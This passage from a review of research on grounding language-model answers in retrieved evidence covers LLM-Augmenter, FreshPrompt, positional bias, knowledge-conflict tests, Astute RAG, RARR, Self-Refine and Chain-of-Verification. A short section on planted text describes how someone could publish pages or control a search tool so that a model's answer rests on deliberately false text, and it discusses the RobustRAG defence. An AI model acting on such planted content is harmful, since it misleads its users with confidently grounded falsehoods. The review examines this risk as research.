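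That system was CORE, the source of LLM-Augmenter's linker and chainer. Ma, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reported in *Open-domain Question Answering via Chain of Reasoning over Heterogeneous Knowledge* that it reached an F1 of 55.7 on the development questions and 54.1 on the test questions. They had trained their answering model on this dataset, where it learned to give short answers. It also read 50 chains of evidence per question, ten times as many as ChatGPT received. CORE's F1 is more than four times that of Peng and colleagues, who call the difference only "a noticeable gap".

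Fixed models have since closed most of the gap. In *N2N-GQA* (2026), Sharafath, Annamalai and colleagues reached an F1 of 57.26 on 500 development questions using GPT-4.1 without any training on the dataset. In *SPARTA* (2026), Park, Kim and Han reported 56.0 for a system built around GPT-5, compared with 65.2 for a trained one. The low scores of 2023 therefore reflect the model and prompts of the time more than any limit on fixed models. Park and colleagues also found annotation errors in 21% of the OTT-QA questions they sampled, counting questions with several right answers of which the dataset lists only one.

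### Changing one part at a time

Peng and colleagues used Customer Service to test individual design choices, again with KF1 as the score. They first varied when the system searched. It scored lowest when it never searched and highest when it always did. A version that searched only when ChatGPT answered that it needed outside knowledge scored in between. This version ran searches for only 24% of the questions, but it missed cases in which evidence would have raised the score.

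Peng and colleagues then varied the feedback. With no feedback, KF1 was 34.07. The standard message raised it to 37.41, and ChatGPT's own criticism raised it to 37.10, so the vague standard message did as well as the more detailed criticism. Perhaps the feedback helped mainly by reminding ChatGPT to use the snippets. KF1 may also be too crude to show the benefit of a specific correction, since replacing a wrong name with the right one changes only a word or two. Peng and colleagues expect self-criticism to be more useful on complex tasks, but did not test this.

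The most informative comparison is with re-ranking, in which the program asked ChatGPT for two answers without feedback and kept the one with the higher KF1. If the loop's gains came only from having a second chance to pass, re-ranking should have done about as well. It raised KF1 slightly but did much worse than the full loop, so the feedback must have changed what ChatGPT wrote. Because KF1 was again the only measure, the comparison can't show whether the feedback made the answers more accurate or just made ChatGPT copy more of the evidence.

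Another variant sent feedback on every first answer, including those that would have passed the check. It improved KF1 less than the full loop did and used more calls to ChatGPT, so the check was useful for leaving good answers unchanged as well as for catching bad ones.

The experiment with a trained Policy gives weaker support. After about 600 conversations, the T5-Base network, trained with KF1 as its reward, began to outperform a policy that chose actions at random. Its KF1 levelled off at about 37.5, averaged over five runs. ChatGPT with hand-written rules scored a similar 37.41, but the two figures may not be comparable, because Peng and colleagues describe reinforcement learning with ChatGPT as future work. Outperforming random choices is also weak evidence for training a policy, because the best search policy they tested was a simple rule to always search.

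### The human study

Peng and colleagues hired experienced workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to compare replies from ChatGPT alone with replies from LLM-Augmenter on 948 randomly chosen Customer Service examples. Using a five-point scale, the workers judged which reply sounded more useful and which speaker sounded more human. Peng and colleagues then converted these ratings into wins, ties and losses.

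| Question | ChatGPT preferred | LLM-Augmenter preferred | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| More useful | 34.07% | 45.07% | 0.15 |
| More human | 30.92% | 35.22% | 0.07 |

The paper's introduction reports the first result as a 32.3% improvement in usefulness. This is a relative figure: 45.07 is 32.3% higher than 34.07. In absolute terms, LLM-Augmenter won 11 percentage points more of the comparisons, and about a fifth were ties. For humanness, the introduction reports a 12.9% gain, but the percentages in the table imply 13.9%.

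The agreement figures are Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. A common rule of thumb is that alpha should be at least 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions. The values here, 0.15 and 0.07, mean that two workers who saw the same pair of replies often disagreed. An average over 948 examples can reveal a real preference despite noisy raters, and Peng and colleagues report that both differences are statistically significant. But such low agreement suggests that the workers had no shared idea of what made a reply useful or human.

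Peng and colleagues describe usefulness as a measure of grounding or hallucination. But workers were asked which reply *sounded* more useful, and a confident false reply can sound very useful. The study also compared ChatGPT alone with the complete system, so it doesn't show how much of any benefit came from the evidence and how much from the feedback. Some workers may have preferred replies just because they were longer.

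The two usefulness percentages, 34.07 and 45.07, also appear as other measurements in the Customer Service results. There, 34.07 is the KF1 score with evidence but no feedback, and 45.07 is the average length of a reply with both evidence and feedback. This may be a coincidence, but a copying error is possible, and the 32.3% gain depends on both percentages.

Peng and colleagues add to the confusion by writing in the limitations section that the current version has no human evaluation. That sentence is probably left over from an earlier draft, but Rayhan and Ashrafuzzaman (2025) repeated it as fact in *LLM Enhancer*.

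### Extra calls, and later uses of the system

Counting shared words takes almost no computation, so the loop's added computation comes from extra calls to the language model. After each failed check, the model writes another complete answer from a prompt that includes the evidence again. Re-ranking and giving feedback on every first answer both require two calls per question, while the full loop requires a second call only when the first answer fails.

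*Knowledge-Augmented Language Model Verification* (Baek, Jeong and colleagues, 2023) gives a rough idea of how often that might happen, though for its own checker. On WebQSP, a set of questions about facts in a knowledge graph, 38% of answers needed correction. Each round of correction took about as much computation as running the whole system once, so one extra round for each of those answers would bring the average to 1.38 times the computation of a single pass.

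Baek and colleagues also built their own version of LLM-Augmenter to compare with their checker. It is a partial replication because they replaced ChatGPT with FLAN, a family of much smaller open models, and used different datasets. They used KF1 to guide the system, but scored its answers by their F1 against the annotated answers. These are the results for the largest FLAN model, which has 3 billion parameters, with evidence from Wikipedia.

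| Questions | Model alone | With retrieval | With retrieval and KF1 check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 16.89 | 19.03 | 31.00 |
| HotpotQA | 21.97 | 35.47 | 46.97 |
| Mintaka | 26.99 | 28.32 | 43.87 |
| WebQSP | 46.20 | 26.40 | 41.21 |

The check improved on plain retrieval by 11 to 16 points in all four cases, which is better evidence for the method than the KF1 gains in the original paper. But the benefit depended on the model. With the smallest FLAN model, the check raised F1 on Natural Questions by only 1.5 points. On WebQSP, retrieval from Wikipedia made the largest model much worse, and the check recovered most of the loss, but the model still did better with no retrieval. KF1 doesn't measure whether evidence is relevant, so an answer that faithfully repeats an irrelevant passage scores well.

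Baek and colleagues let systems with a check withhold an answer, whereas plain retrieval always gave one. Their results table does not report coverage, the share of questions that received an answer. Some of these gains may therefore come from leaving out difficult questions instead of answering them correctly.

Rayhan and Ashrafuzzaman borrowed less of the design. Their system merges results from Google, Wikipedia and DuckDuckGo for an open model, Mistral 7B, but it has no feedback loop, so it does not test LLM-Augmenter's central idea. They also treated the 0.48 precision of ChatGPT alone on Wiki QA as close to the 0.52 they measured for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and took this as support for their test method. But 0.48 is a percentage and 0.52 is a fraction, so the scores differ by a factor of about 100. The scores also come from different datasets, OTT-QA and an older one named WikiQA.

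## Controlled experiments on finding and presenting evidence

In tests of LLM-Augmenter on Wiki QA, linking and chaining the evidence more than tripled F1, a larger gain than feedback produced. Other researchers have studied evidence on its own by giving a fixed model the same questions several times, changing only the passages in its prompt or the way a program finds them, and comparing the answers.

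### What good evidence adds

An early example is FreshPrompt, which Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) introduced in *FreshLLMs*. The method sends the user's question to Google word for word and collects text snippets with their sources and dates. It keeps the ten most recent snippets and puts them in the prompt from oldest to newest, with the newest just before the question. The prompt begins with five worked examples that show how to reason from evidence to an answer.

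Vu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 500 questions in April 2023. Some of the answers never change, some change over several years, and some change within a year. A quarter of the questions had a false premise. For example, one asked in which round Novak Djokovic lost at the 2022 Australian Open, where he was not allowed to play. Under strict grading, an answer earned credit only if every claim in it was true and up to date. The score therefore measures factual correctness, whether or not the snippets support the answer.

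| Prompt | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 28.6% |
| FreshPrompt, 1 evidence item | 61.4% |
| FreshPrompt, 5 items | 70.6% |
| FreshPrompt, 10 items | 75.6% |
| FreshPrompt, 15 items | 77.6% |

With ten items, accuracy was 47.0 points higher than with GPT-4 alone. Some of that gain may come from the worked examples, which GPT-4 alone did not get. Some also comes from questions that GPT-4 alone declined to answer. Without search results, it refused 60% of the questions about fast-changing facts, and a refusal scored the same as a false answer.

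The four FreshPrompt rows are a cleaner comparison because only the number of items changes. Going from one item to five added 9.2 points, the next five added 5.0 and the last five added 2.0. The single item was the most recent one, which was not always the most relevant, so a longer list was also more likely to include a useful snippet.

The choice of retriever can matter just as much. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (RAG is retrieval-augmented generation), tested Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, with the top five passages from each of several retrievers. The model answered 51.2% of questions correctly with passages from BM25, the word-matching formula, and 68.0% with passages from BGE, which compares vectors. Using a second model to re-rank the first 25 results raised the BM25 figure by 8.1 points, to 59.3%, but the BGE figure by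 only 0.5 points, to 68.5%.

Better retrievers also returned more passages that looked relevant but did not contain the answer. Cuconasu and colleagues measured how distracting such a passage is by showing it to a model on its own, with an instruction to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if it did not answer the question. For a question $q$ and a passage $p$, the distracting effect is

$$\text{DE}_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

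A score near 1 means that the model almost always tries to answer from a passage that can't help. For over 60% of questions, the top ten results included at least one passage with a score above 0.8. In a test with one relevant passage and four others, replacing a harmless passage with one of these strong distractors lowered accuracy by about 6 or 7 points, depending on the distractor's position.

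Removing weak passages before the model reads them can help, but only if the retriever's scores reflect relevance. Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, dropped passages whose BM25 scores fell below a calibrated threshold. Llama 3 8B then answered from the rest, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the answers were consistent. On one set of expert questions, filtering raised the share of consistent answers from 53.0% to 59.5%. On two sets of financial questions, it lowered the share from 59.7% to 49.5% and from 65.3% to 49.7%. BM25 often failed to find the right passage for the financial questions, so its high scores were a poor sign of relevance.

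Search results can also make a model worse on questions it could have answered from memory. Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Astute RAG*, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet ten passages from Google for each of about 1,000 questions.

| Questions | Model alone | With ten passages |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (general) | 47.1% | 44.4% |
| TriviaQA (general) | 82.0% | 76.7% |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 50.4% | 58.0% |
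| PopQA (including obscure subjects) | 29.8% | 36.0% |

The passages helped on the biomedical questions and PopQA but hurt on the two general sets. Roughly 70% of the retrieved passages did not directly contain the right answer.

### How the search proceeds

FreshPrompt runs one search per question, which works well when the question contains everything the search needs. Multi-hop questions often leave out a needed detail. For example, *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) discusses a question about which role the star of the film *Claudine's Return* played in the sitcom *Married... with Children*. The star is Christina Applegate, who played Kelly Bundy, but her name is not in the question. A search for the question's own words may find the film's cast list but not the page about her role.

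Several methods let later searches use what earlier ones found.

| Method | When it searches | What it searches for |
|---|---|---|
| FreshPrompt | Once, before the answer | The user's question |
| Self-Ask | After the model writes a sub-question | The sub-question |
| ReAct | When a reasoning step ends in a call to a search tool | A query the model writes |
| IRCoT | Between sentences of the model's reasoning | The latest sentence |
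| FLARE | When the model drafts a sentence containing improbable tokens | The draft sentence |
| Current search agents | Whenever the model chooses, until it decides to stop | Any query the model writes |

With Self-Ask, the model would first generate the sub-question of who starred in *Claudine's Return*, get the name Christina Applegate, and then generate a second sub-question about which role Applegate played in the sitcom. ReAct and IRCoT reach the second search through the model's written reasoning instead of an explicit sub-question. FLARE has the model draft its next sentence, and if the draft contains low-probability tokens, it runs a search and replaces the draft. It therefore needs token probabilities, which a text-only interface does not provide. Huang notes that a program could also search with a complete draft answer, which supplies more names and relationships but also more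 unsupported assumptions.

All these methods depend on the linking fact being correct. Suppose the model wrongly identifies the film's star as Katey Sagal, another actress in the sitcom. It then searches for Sagal's role and finds an accurate page saying she played Peggy Bundy, which any further search on Sagal will confirm. The final answer, Peggy Bundy, is wrong, although the last passage is true and the model read it correctly. A checker that compares only the second step with its passage will find full support. To catch the error, it would also have to check the claim about the film's star.

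Sub-questions are not always better than a single search. In tests by Vu and colleagues, Self-Ask raised GPT-4's strict accuracy on multi-hop questions from 25.9% to 55.6%, but FreshPrompt reached 66.7% with one search. The prompts and the amount of evidence also differed, so this is not a clean comparison of search strategies. Huang argues that a fair comparison needs the same document collection for every method, separate scores for finding evidence and for answering, and a count of the searches and model calls. Otherwise, it is unclear whether a method scored higher because it found a passage the other missed or because it made better use of a passage both found.

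Current agents choose their own queries and decide when they have read enough. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tests how well this works by comparing six frontier models on collections where the answer is easy to find and on collections that bury it four or five steps deep. The models' scores lay within 6.5 points of one another on the easy collections but spread over 13.9 points when the evidence was buried. The differences between individual models were within sampling noise, so the test does not establish a ranking, but it suggests that easy collections hide differences in search ability. Every model also used at least about as many resources on a wrong answer as on a right one, so a long search does not indicate that the answer is correct.

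These agents make it less clear what counts as a fixed model. In FreshPrompt, the search strategy is ordinary code around GPT-4, so an engineer can change it without changing the model. Later developers trained models to decide when to search, which puts part of the strategy into the parameters. Such a model is still fixed for a customer who uses it through a text interface and changes nothing inside it, but an experimenter can no longer replace the whole search strategy while holding the model constant. The surrounding program can filter an agent's claims after the search, but by then the agent has already chosen what to read.

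### When the passages are not enough

Retrieved passages can be on the right subject without containing the answer. Joren and colleagues define the context as all the evidence in the prompt, and call it sufficient if it allows some plausible answer to the question. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to say which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. A context is insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory.

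This definition does not require the answer to be true. A page that gives the wrong date for someone's birthday is still sufficient for a question about that birthday. A program can therefore test for sufficiency without a reference answer. Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro for this test, and its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples.

They then sorted the answers of several models by whether the context was sufficient. Even with sufficient context, these models sometimes answered incorrectly, and usually did so more often than they declined to answer. Better retrieval alone would not have fixed these errors, because the information was already in the prompt. Sometimes the model failed to combine facts from several passages, and sometimes the source disagreed with the dataset's reference answer.

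The stronger models still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. In the question about *Claudine's Return*, the passages listed actresses but not their sitcom roles, and the model could supply the missing role from memory. Other correct answers came from guessing on a yes-or-no question or interpreting an ambiguous question the right way. These answers are correct but not fully grounded, like "Chen" in the example of the town's mayor.

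Adding passages also made models decline to answer less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieved text but only 52% with it. For Gemini 1.5 Pro the figure fell from 100% to 18.6%, and for GPT-4o from 34.4% to 31.2%. Many of the new answers were correct, so accuracy rose overall. But the models also gave wrong answers where they had previously given none, and Joren and colleagues suggest that the mere presence of context may make a model more confident.

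Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency rating with the model's own estimate of its confidence to decide when to withhold an answer. Refusing every question with insufficient context would have lost all the correct answers in that group. They fitted a logistic regression to predict false answers from the two signals and withheld an answer when the predicted risk was too high. Changing the threshold trades accuracy against coverage, the share of questions answered. For Gemini 1.5 Pro on HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions, the combination was over 5 points more accurate than confidence alone at about 70% coverage. For Gemma 27B on Musique, a harder set, the sufficiency rating added nothing.

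### When the model overlooks the answer

A model may also miss an answer in its prompt because of the answer's position. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave a model 2,655 questions, each with one Wikipedia passage that contained the answer and 9, 19 or 29 that did not. They changed the position of the answer passage and kept everything else the same.

Accuracy was usually highest when the answer passage came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the drop could exceed 20 points. With 20 or 30 passages, its lowest accuracy was below the 56.1% it scored with no passages. It scored 88.3% when it received only the answer passage.

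Later results depend on the model and the length of the prompt. *HELMET* (2024) extends the test to 128,000 tokens and finds that models generally do best when the answer is near the end of the prompt. In long prompts, they often do better with the answer in the middle than at the start.

Large current models show much smaller differences. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed an answer passage at five positions among 20 documents. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model. The gap was sometimes larger in other languages, reaching 6.2 points in Arabic for DeepSeek-V4 and 9.8 in Spanish for Qwen3-1.7B. Li and colleagues also report that models that reason at length before answering show almost no position effect.

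Even the 2.1-point gap may overstate the problem for GPT-5.2. It is the highest of five scores minus the lowest, so random variation alone would make it greater than zero. With 500 questions per language, the gap is only about ten answers. But an average over all positions can hide low accuracy at one of them. *Make Position Uninformative* (2026) argues that users can rely only on the accuracy at the worst position, since they don't control where the answer appears.

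Small models can still have a strong preference for where evidence appears. In *Lost at the End* (2026), a model with 7 billion parameters answered questions about images using ten passages. It scored 9.17 points higher with one answer passage in first place than with two in fifth and tenth place.

Cuconasu and colleagues found that, with real search results, putting the best passages where the model attends most had no reliable benefit over a random order. For Qwen 2.5 7B, an order designed to favour relevant passages gave 71.7% accuracy and a random one 71.0%. They attribute this to retrievers tending to rank strong distractors highly alongside relevant passages, so moving the top results to a favoured place also makes the distractors more prominent. Ordering by date had a similarly small effect in FreshPrompt, where GPT-4 scored 74.8% with snippets ordered from oldest to newest and 72.4%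 with snippets in random order.

### When the evidence contradicts memory

Researchers test whether a model's answer comes from a passage or from memory by making the two disagree. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) swapped names in passages. For example, they took a passage saying that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917, replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan", and asked whom the United States fought in the First World War. A model that follows the passage should answer "Taiwan", so an answer of "Germany" indicates that it is relying on memory.

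They used only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage, and calculated a memorization ratio:

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers that keep the original name and $p_s$ the share that adopt the substitute. The ratio excludes answers that give neither name, though models also gave many of these on the altered passages. A model trained on Natural Questions still gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and one trained on news questions up to 75%.

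Longpre and colleagues had trained these models to answer from a single retrieved passage, so the results do not carry over directly to a fixed model. The training seems to have affected memorization. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports memorization ratios below 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on TriviaQA for a system trained with several passages at once.

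Name swaps can also produce absurd text. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a passage that calls London the capital of the USA and the home of the Washington Monument. ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C.", perhaps because the rest of the sentence revealed the swap.

Xie and colleagues therefore compared name swaps with complete false accounts. Each model first answered a question from memory and wrote a short passage in support. ChatGPT then wrote a coherent passage supporting a different answer. An entailment model, trained to judge whether one text follows from another, confirmed that each passage supported its answer. They also dropped any question on which the model changed its answer after reading its own passage, so the remaining questions tested firm memories. One invented passage presented Néma, a town in Mauritania, as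 the capital of the Kingdom of France and described its royal palace.

The fixed models often kept their original answers despite the name swaps, but changed them to match most of the coherent accounts. The table shows memorization ratios on PopQA for different mixtures of passages.

| Passages in the prompt | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Two against memory | 3.7% | 8.9% |
| One for memory, two against | 30.0% | 50.3% |
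| One for memory, one against | 43.0% | 65.4% |
| Two for memory | 99.8% | 99.8% |

When every passage contradicted its memory, GPT-4 nearly always followed the passages. When one passage agreed with its memory and another didn't, it chose the memory answer about two-thirds of the time. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias. Familiar wording may also have contributed, since the model under test had written the passage that supported its memory. Passage order also affected some models. PaLM 2's ratio of memory answers was 38.6% when the passage supporting its memory came first and 72.2% when it came second.

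Neither a high nor a low ratio is good in itself, because the ratio measures only which source the model follows, not whether that source is right. GPT-4's answers from memory were wrong on 48.7% of the PopQA questions, so a contradicting passage was often correct.

### Letting the model compare its sources

Real search results raise the same difficulty. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the model's memory and the retrieved text led to conflicting answers on 19.2% of questions. Memory was right in 47.4% of those cases and the retrieved text in 52.6%, so always relying on one source would give the wrong answer in about half of these conflicts.

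Astute RAG has a fixed model compare its memory with the retrieved passages. The model first writes a passage from memory, or writes nothing if it has no reliable information. The program adds this passage to the retrieved ones and labels each as memory or external. The model then groups passages that agree, separates those that conflict and discards irrelevant ones. Finally, it proposes an answer for each group and chooses the most reliable, based on the source, the number of passages that agree and how thorough they are. By default this takes two calls to the model, one to write the passage and one to group the passages and choose an answer.

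In one example, the model was asked who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*, and the passage it wrote wrongly named Zachary Levi. One retrieved passage also seemed to support Levi, but four others named Jason Lee, and the model chose Lee.

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Astute RAG answered 61.7% of questions correctly, compared with 55.5% for ordinary retrieval and 54.5% for the model alone. It chose the right answer in about 80% of conflicts. Wang and colleagues also tested both methods with five unhelpful passages per question. Ordinary retrieval scored more than 50 points below the model alone, while Astute RAG scored close to it.

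Adding the labels had a small and uneven effect. It raised accuracy by 2.1 points on Natural Questions, lowered it by 0.7 on TriviaQA, and raised it by 0.6 overall. The roughly 1,000 questions came from four datasets, so these changes amount to only about half a dozen answers on Natural Questions and about two on TriviaQA. Most of Astute RAG's advantage must come from other parts of the method, such as grouping the passages or adding passages written by the model.

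Counting passages that agree is also a weak test of reliability. Huang points out that several web pages may copy the same article, and several passages generated by the model may repeat the same error. The four passages for Jason Lee are good evidence only if the name did not come from the same source in all of them.

### Outdated, false and planted text

A clear passage can still mislead if it is outdated. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jenkins and Cardei, 2026) describes a claim that there were fewer than 40,626 confirmed coronavirus cases on 10 February 2020. One revision of a Wikipedia paragraph gives 40,625 cases and another gives 40,627. A program that retrieves only the first will find support for the claim, and one that retrieves only the second will find a contradiction. A program that retrieves both can at least report the conflict.

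Dates can help a model choose between versions of a fact, but only somewhat. With FreshPrompt, which included dates when the search results had them, GPT-4 correctly answered 59.2% of questions about fast-changing facts and 94.4% of questions about facts that never change. Keeping only the text of each snippet, without dates or other details, lowered its overall accuracy by less than one percentage point.

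Deliberately false text is harder to handle because its author can make it both current and coherent. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, passages invented by ChatGPT misled ChatGPT itself when no other passage contradicted them. Someone could exploit this without access to the model by publishing a page that a retriever will find or by controlling a search tool. The resulting answer would be grounded in the planted text, so a checker that used only that text would accept it.

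One defence, RobustRAG, has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers, which limits the harm a few bad passages can do. When Wang and colleagues tested it on ordinary search results, it scored 56.5% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a point above plain retrieval. With Gemini 1.5 Pro it scored only 45.6%, compared with 53.7% for plain retrieval, and often refused to answer. It also needs most of the passages to be sound, because it does not use the model's memory to correct them.

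### Isolating one cause

All these experiments can attribute a change in the answers to a change in the evidence. *Mixing Matters* (2026) tests the effect of position especially carefully. For each question, it uses ten prompts that contain the same nine irrelevant documents and differ only in where the answer document appears. A prompt without the answer document shows how often the model answers correctly anyway, and a prompt with only that document shows whether the model can use it at all. Shuffling the irrelevant documents changed average accuracy by at most 2.3 points, so their order had little influence.

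The experiments achieve this precision by arranging conditions that a real search rarely provides. Each test has exactly one answer document, and the experimenter knows which it is. Real results may contain several such documents, or none, mixed with strong distractors. This is why, in the work of Cuconasu and colleagues, the answer document's position could change accuracy by several points in controlled tests, while careful ordering gained nothing with real search results. The accounts invented by Xie and colleagues are also artificial. They show that a model can follow a coherent falsehood, but not how often a search engine would return one.

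Most of the tests also use questions with short answers, which are easy to compare with a reference answer. In a longer answer, a model may take one claim from a passage and the next from memory, and a single score for the whole answer would not show which claim was unsupported.

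## Controlled experiments on revising answers with feedback

A second attempt has an advantage only if it can draw on something the first lacked. A search can supply a fact that was in neither the prompt nor the model's memory. A second reading of the same passage may turn up a date the model ignored. Huang notes that even asking the model the same question again can expose disagreement among its answers. In most of LLM-Augmenter's experiments, the second attempt had the same evidence as the first, plus a stock message about inconsistency. Other researchers have tried feedback with more information, such as the model's own criticism or a new search for each claim in a draft.

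### Searching after the draft

Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, began with a finished draft and searched for evidence afterwards. RARR stands for "Retrofit Attribution using Research and Revision". It accepts text from any model, so the model that wrote the draft can stay fixed. Gao and colleagues used PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, to write questions, test agreement and edit, with a few worked examples in each prompt. The program works in five steps:

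1. PaLM writes questions that cover the checkable points in the draft. The program runs this step three times and pools the questions.
2. For each question, the program fetches five web pages through Google, cuts them into snippets of four sentences and keeps the snippet that a small trained model rates most relevant.
3. PaLM states the answer that the draft implies and the answer that the snippet implies, then judges whether they agree.
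4. If they disagree, PaLM identifies the span at fault and rewrites the text with as little other change as possible. The program rejects an edit that changes more than 50 characters or more than half the length of the original text.
5. The program attaches a report of at most five snippets.

To choose the snippets for the report, the program looks for the set $A$ that maximises

$$\text{Cover}(A) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{e \in A} S(q_i, e)$$

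where $q_1, \dots, q_N$ are the questions and $S(q_i, e)$ is the relevance of snippet $e$ to question $q_i$. Each question counts only its best snippet, so a second snippet on the same point adds little.

One worked example in the prompts concerns the nasal cycle, in which airflow switches from one nostril to the other. In the draft, the switch happens about every 45 minutes during sleep. A search on how often nostrils switch returns an article about a small 2016 study in which the average was about two hours. The edit changes only "45 minutes" to "2 hours". Gao and colleagues wrote this example to show PaLM what to do, so it is not a test result. The snippet doesn't fully support the revised claim, because it doesn't mention sleep.

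Searching with questions also reduces bias towards the draft's claims. One draft stated that California produces the most peaches. Searching for that sentence found an article supporting it, while searching for "Which state produces the most peaches?" found a newer article naming South Carolina.

### Support gained, meaning lost

Human raters judged whether the snippets in the report fully supported each sentence, and the attribution score is the share of sentences that passed. The raters also judged whether the revision completely kept the draft's intent. Without this measure, an editor could get a perfect attribution score by replacing the draft with a retrieved page.

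Gao and colleagues compared RARR with EFEC, an editing model that other researchers had trained on Wikipedia passages. They gave both the same evidence and tested them on three sets of 150 passages each: PaLM's answers to Natural Questions, PaLM's reasoning on the yes-or-no questions of StrategyQA, and replies by LaMDA, another Google model, to the conversational questions of QReCC.

| Drafts | Editor | Attribution before | Attribution after | Intent kept |
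|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | EFEC | 35.4% | 48.3% | 16.0% |
| Natural Questions | RARR | 35.4% | 43.4% | 90.0% |
| StrategyQA | EFEC | 24.5% | 51.7% | 6.0% |
| StrategyQA | RARR | 24.5% | 31.5% | 92.6% |
| QReCC | EFEC | 13.2% | 48.7% | 39.7% |
| QReCC | RARR | 13.2% | 28.3% | 95.6% |

On Natural Questions, EFEC raised attribution by 12.9 points and RARR by 8.0, but EFEC preserved the original intent in 16% of cases, compared with 90% for RARR. EFEC often improved attribution by deleting material. For example, one draft named the head of an Indian pay commission and said the commission was created in 2014 and reported in 2016. EFEC cut this to a single sentence about the creation date, which the evidence fully supported. RARR changed only the year of the report, from 2016 to 2015, which was correct.

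EFEC's developers trained it on single sentences, so its tendency to shorten passages may reflect that training more than a general weakness of trained editors. RARR also rejects large edits, which makes it likely to preserve a draft. Still, fewer than half of the Natural Questions sentences were fully supported after RARR's edits, partly because RARR tends to keep a claim when it finds no evidence either way. Gao and colleagues edited 30 drafts by hand until they judged every sentence supported, and by their preservation score they needed to change only about 12% of the text.

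The RARR paper also reports a rough test of factual correctness, in which PaLM read each revised text and extracted a short answer. RARR's edits improved accuracy on Natural Questions by roughly 5%, but accuracy on StrategyQA fell slightly for every editor tested. In one bad edit, the draft correctly said that the series *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC. PaLM changed the network after the search found a page inviting people to watch the show on MeTV, which airs reruns. In another, PaLM corrected Homer Simpson's five fingers to four but kept the conclusion that he could count to five on one hand.

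The agreement test prevents some needless edits. When Gao and colleagues removed it and edited after every search, an automatic attribution score on Natural Questions fell from 54.9 to 50.6, and more of the text changed. After one edit, the text stated that ships' ballast water had brought a starfish to the Great Barrier Reef, although the snippet mentioned neither the starfish nor the reef.

### The model's own criticism

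A model that found its own mistakes could save some of the time and money spent on searching. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Self-Refine*, using three prompts to a single model. The model writes a draft, criticizes it in specific terms, and then rewrites it to take the criticism into account, with a separate prompt for each step. Later rounds include all earlier drafts and criticisms. The loop stops after four rounds, or sooner if the criticism indicates that the answer needs no more work.

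| Task, with GPT-4 | One attempt | Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue replies | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Sentences that must include up to 30 given concepts | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Making code faster | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Maths problems | 92.9 | 93.1 |

The dialogue figures are shares of head-to-head comparisons, so judges preferred the revised reply about three times as often as the original. A model can detect from the text alone that a reply is dull or lacks a required concept, but an arithmetic mistake is harder to detect. In 94% of cases on the maths problems, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain in maths rose to more than 5 points.

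Detailed criticism helped most on tasks with a clear style to aim for. When rewriting reviews to reverse their sentiment, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. For code, the scores were closer, at 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8. None of the seven tasks involved checking facts against a source, so these gains don't carry over to the kind of question LLM-Augmenter handled, where ChatGPT's own criticism did no better than the stock message.

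### Asking about each claim separately

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, changed what they asked the model, also without giving it new evidence. The model writes a draft, plans questions about the facts in it, answers them, and then uses the answers to rewrite the draft. When asked for politicians born in New York City, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg, but when asked where each of them was born, it correctly answered Chicago and Boston.

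The main tests used Llama 65B, an open model from Meta. Only about 17% of the names in its lists were right, but it answered about 70% of the questions about individual names correctly. The model therefore contained information that it did not use when writing a list.

Hiding the draft while the model answers the questions helps, since a model tends to repeat an earlier mistake that is in its prompt. On short biographies, the drafts scored 55.9 on an automatic measure of the share of supported facts. The score rose to 60.8 when the model planned and answered the questions in one prompt that included the draft, and to 63.7 when each question had its own prompt without the draft. Adding a separate step to compare the answers with the draft raised it to 71.4. Open questions also worked better than yes-or-no questions, to which the model tended to answer yes.

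Much of the improvement came from deletion. On list questions drawn from Wikidata, a public database of facts, the best version cut the average number of wrong names per answer from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also cut the number of right names by more than a third, from 0.59 to 0.38. The biographies went from 16.6 facts to 12.3. Multiplying these counts by the scores gives about 9.3 supported facts before and 8.8 after, while unsupported facts fell from about 7.3 to 3.5. On questions with several short answers, the method did add right answers, raising recall from 0.38 to 0.46.

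Asking the model separate questions can't recover a fact that it never learned. The search-based product Perplexity AI still did better on the rarest facts in the biographies.

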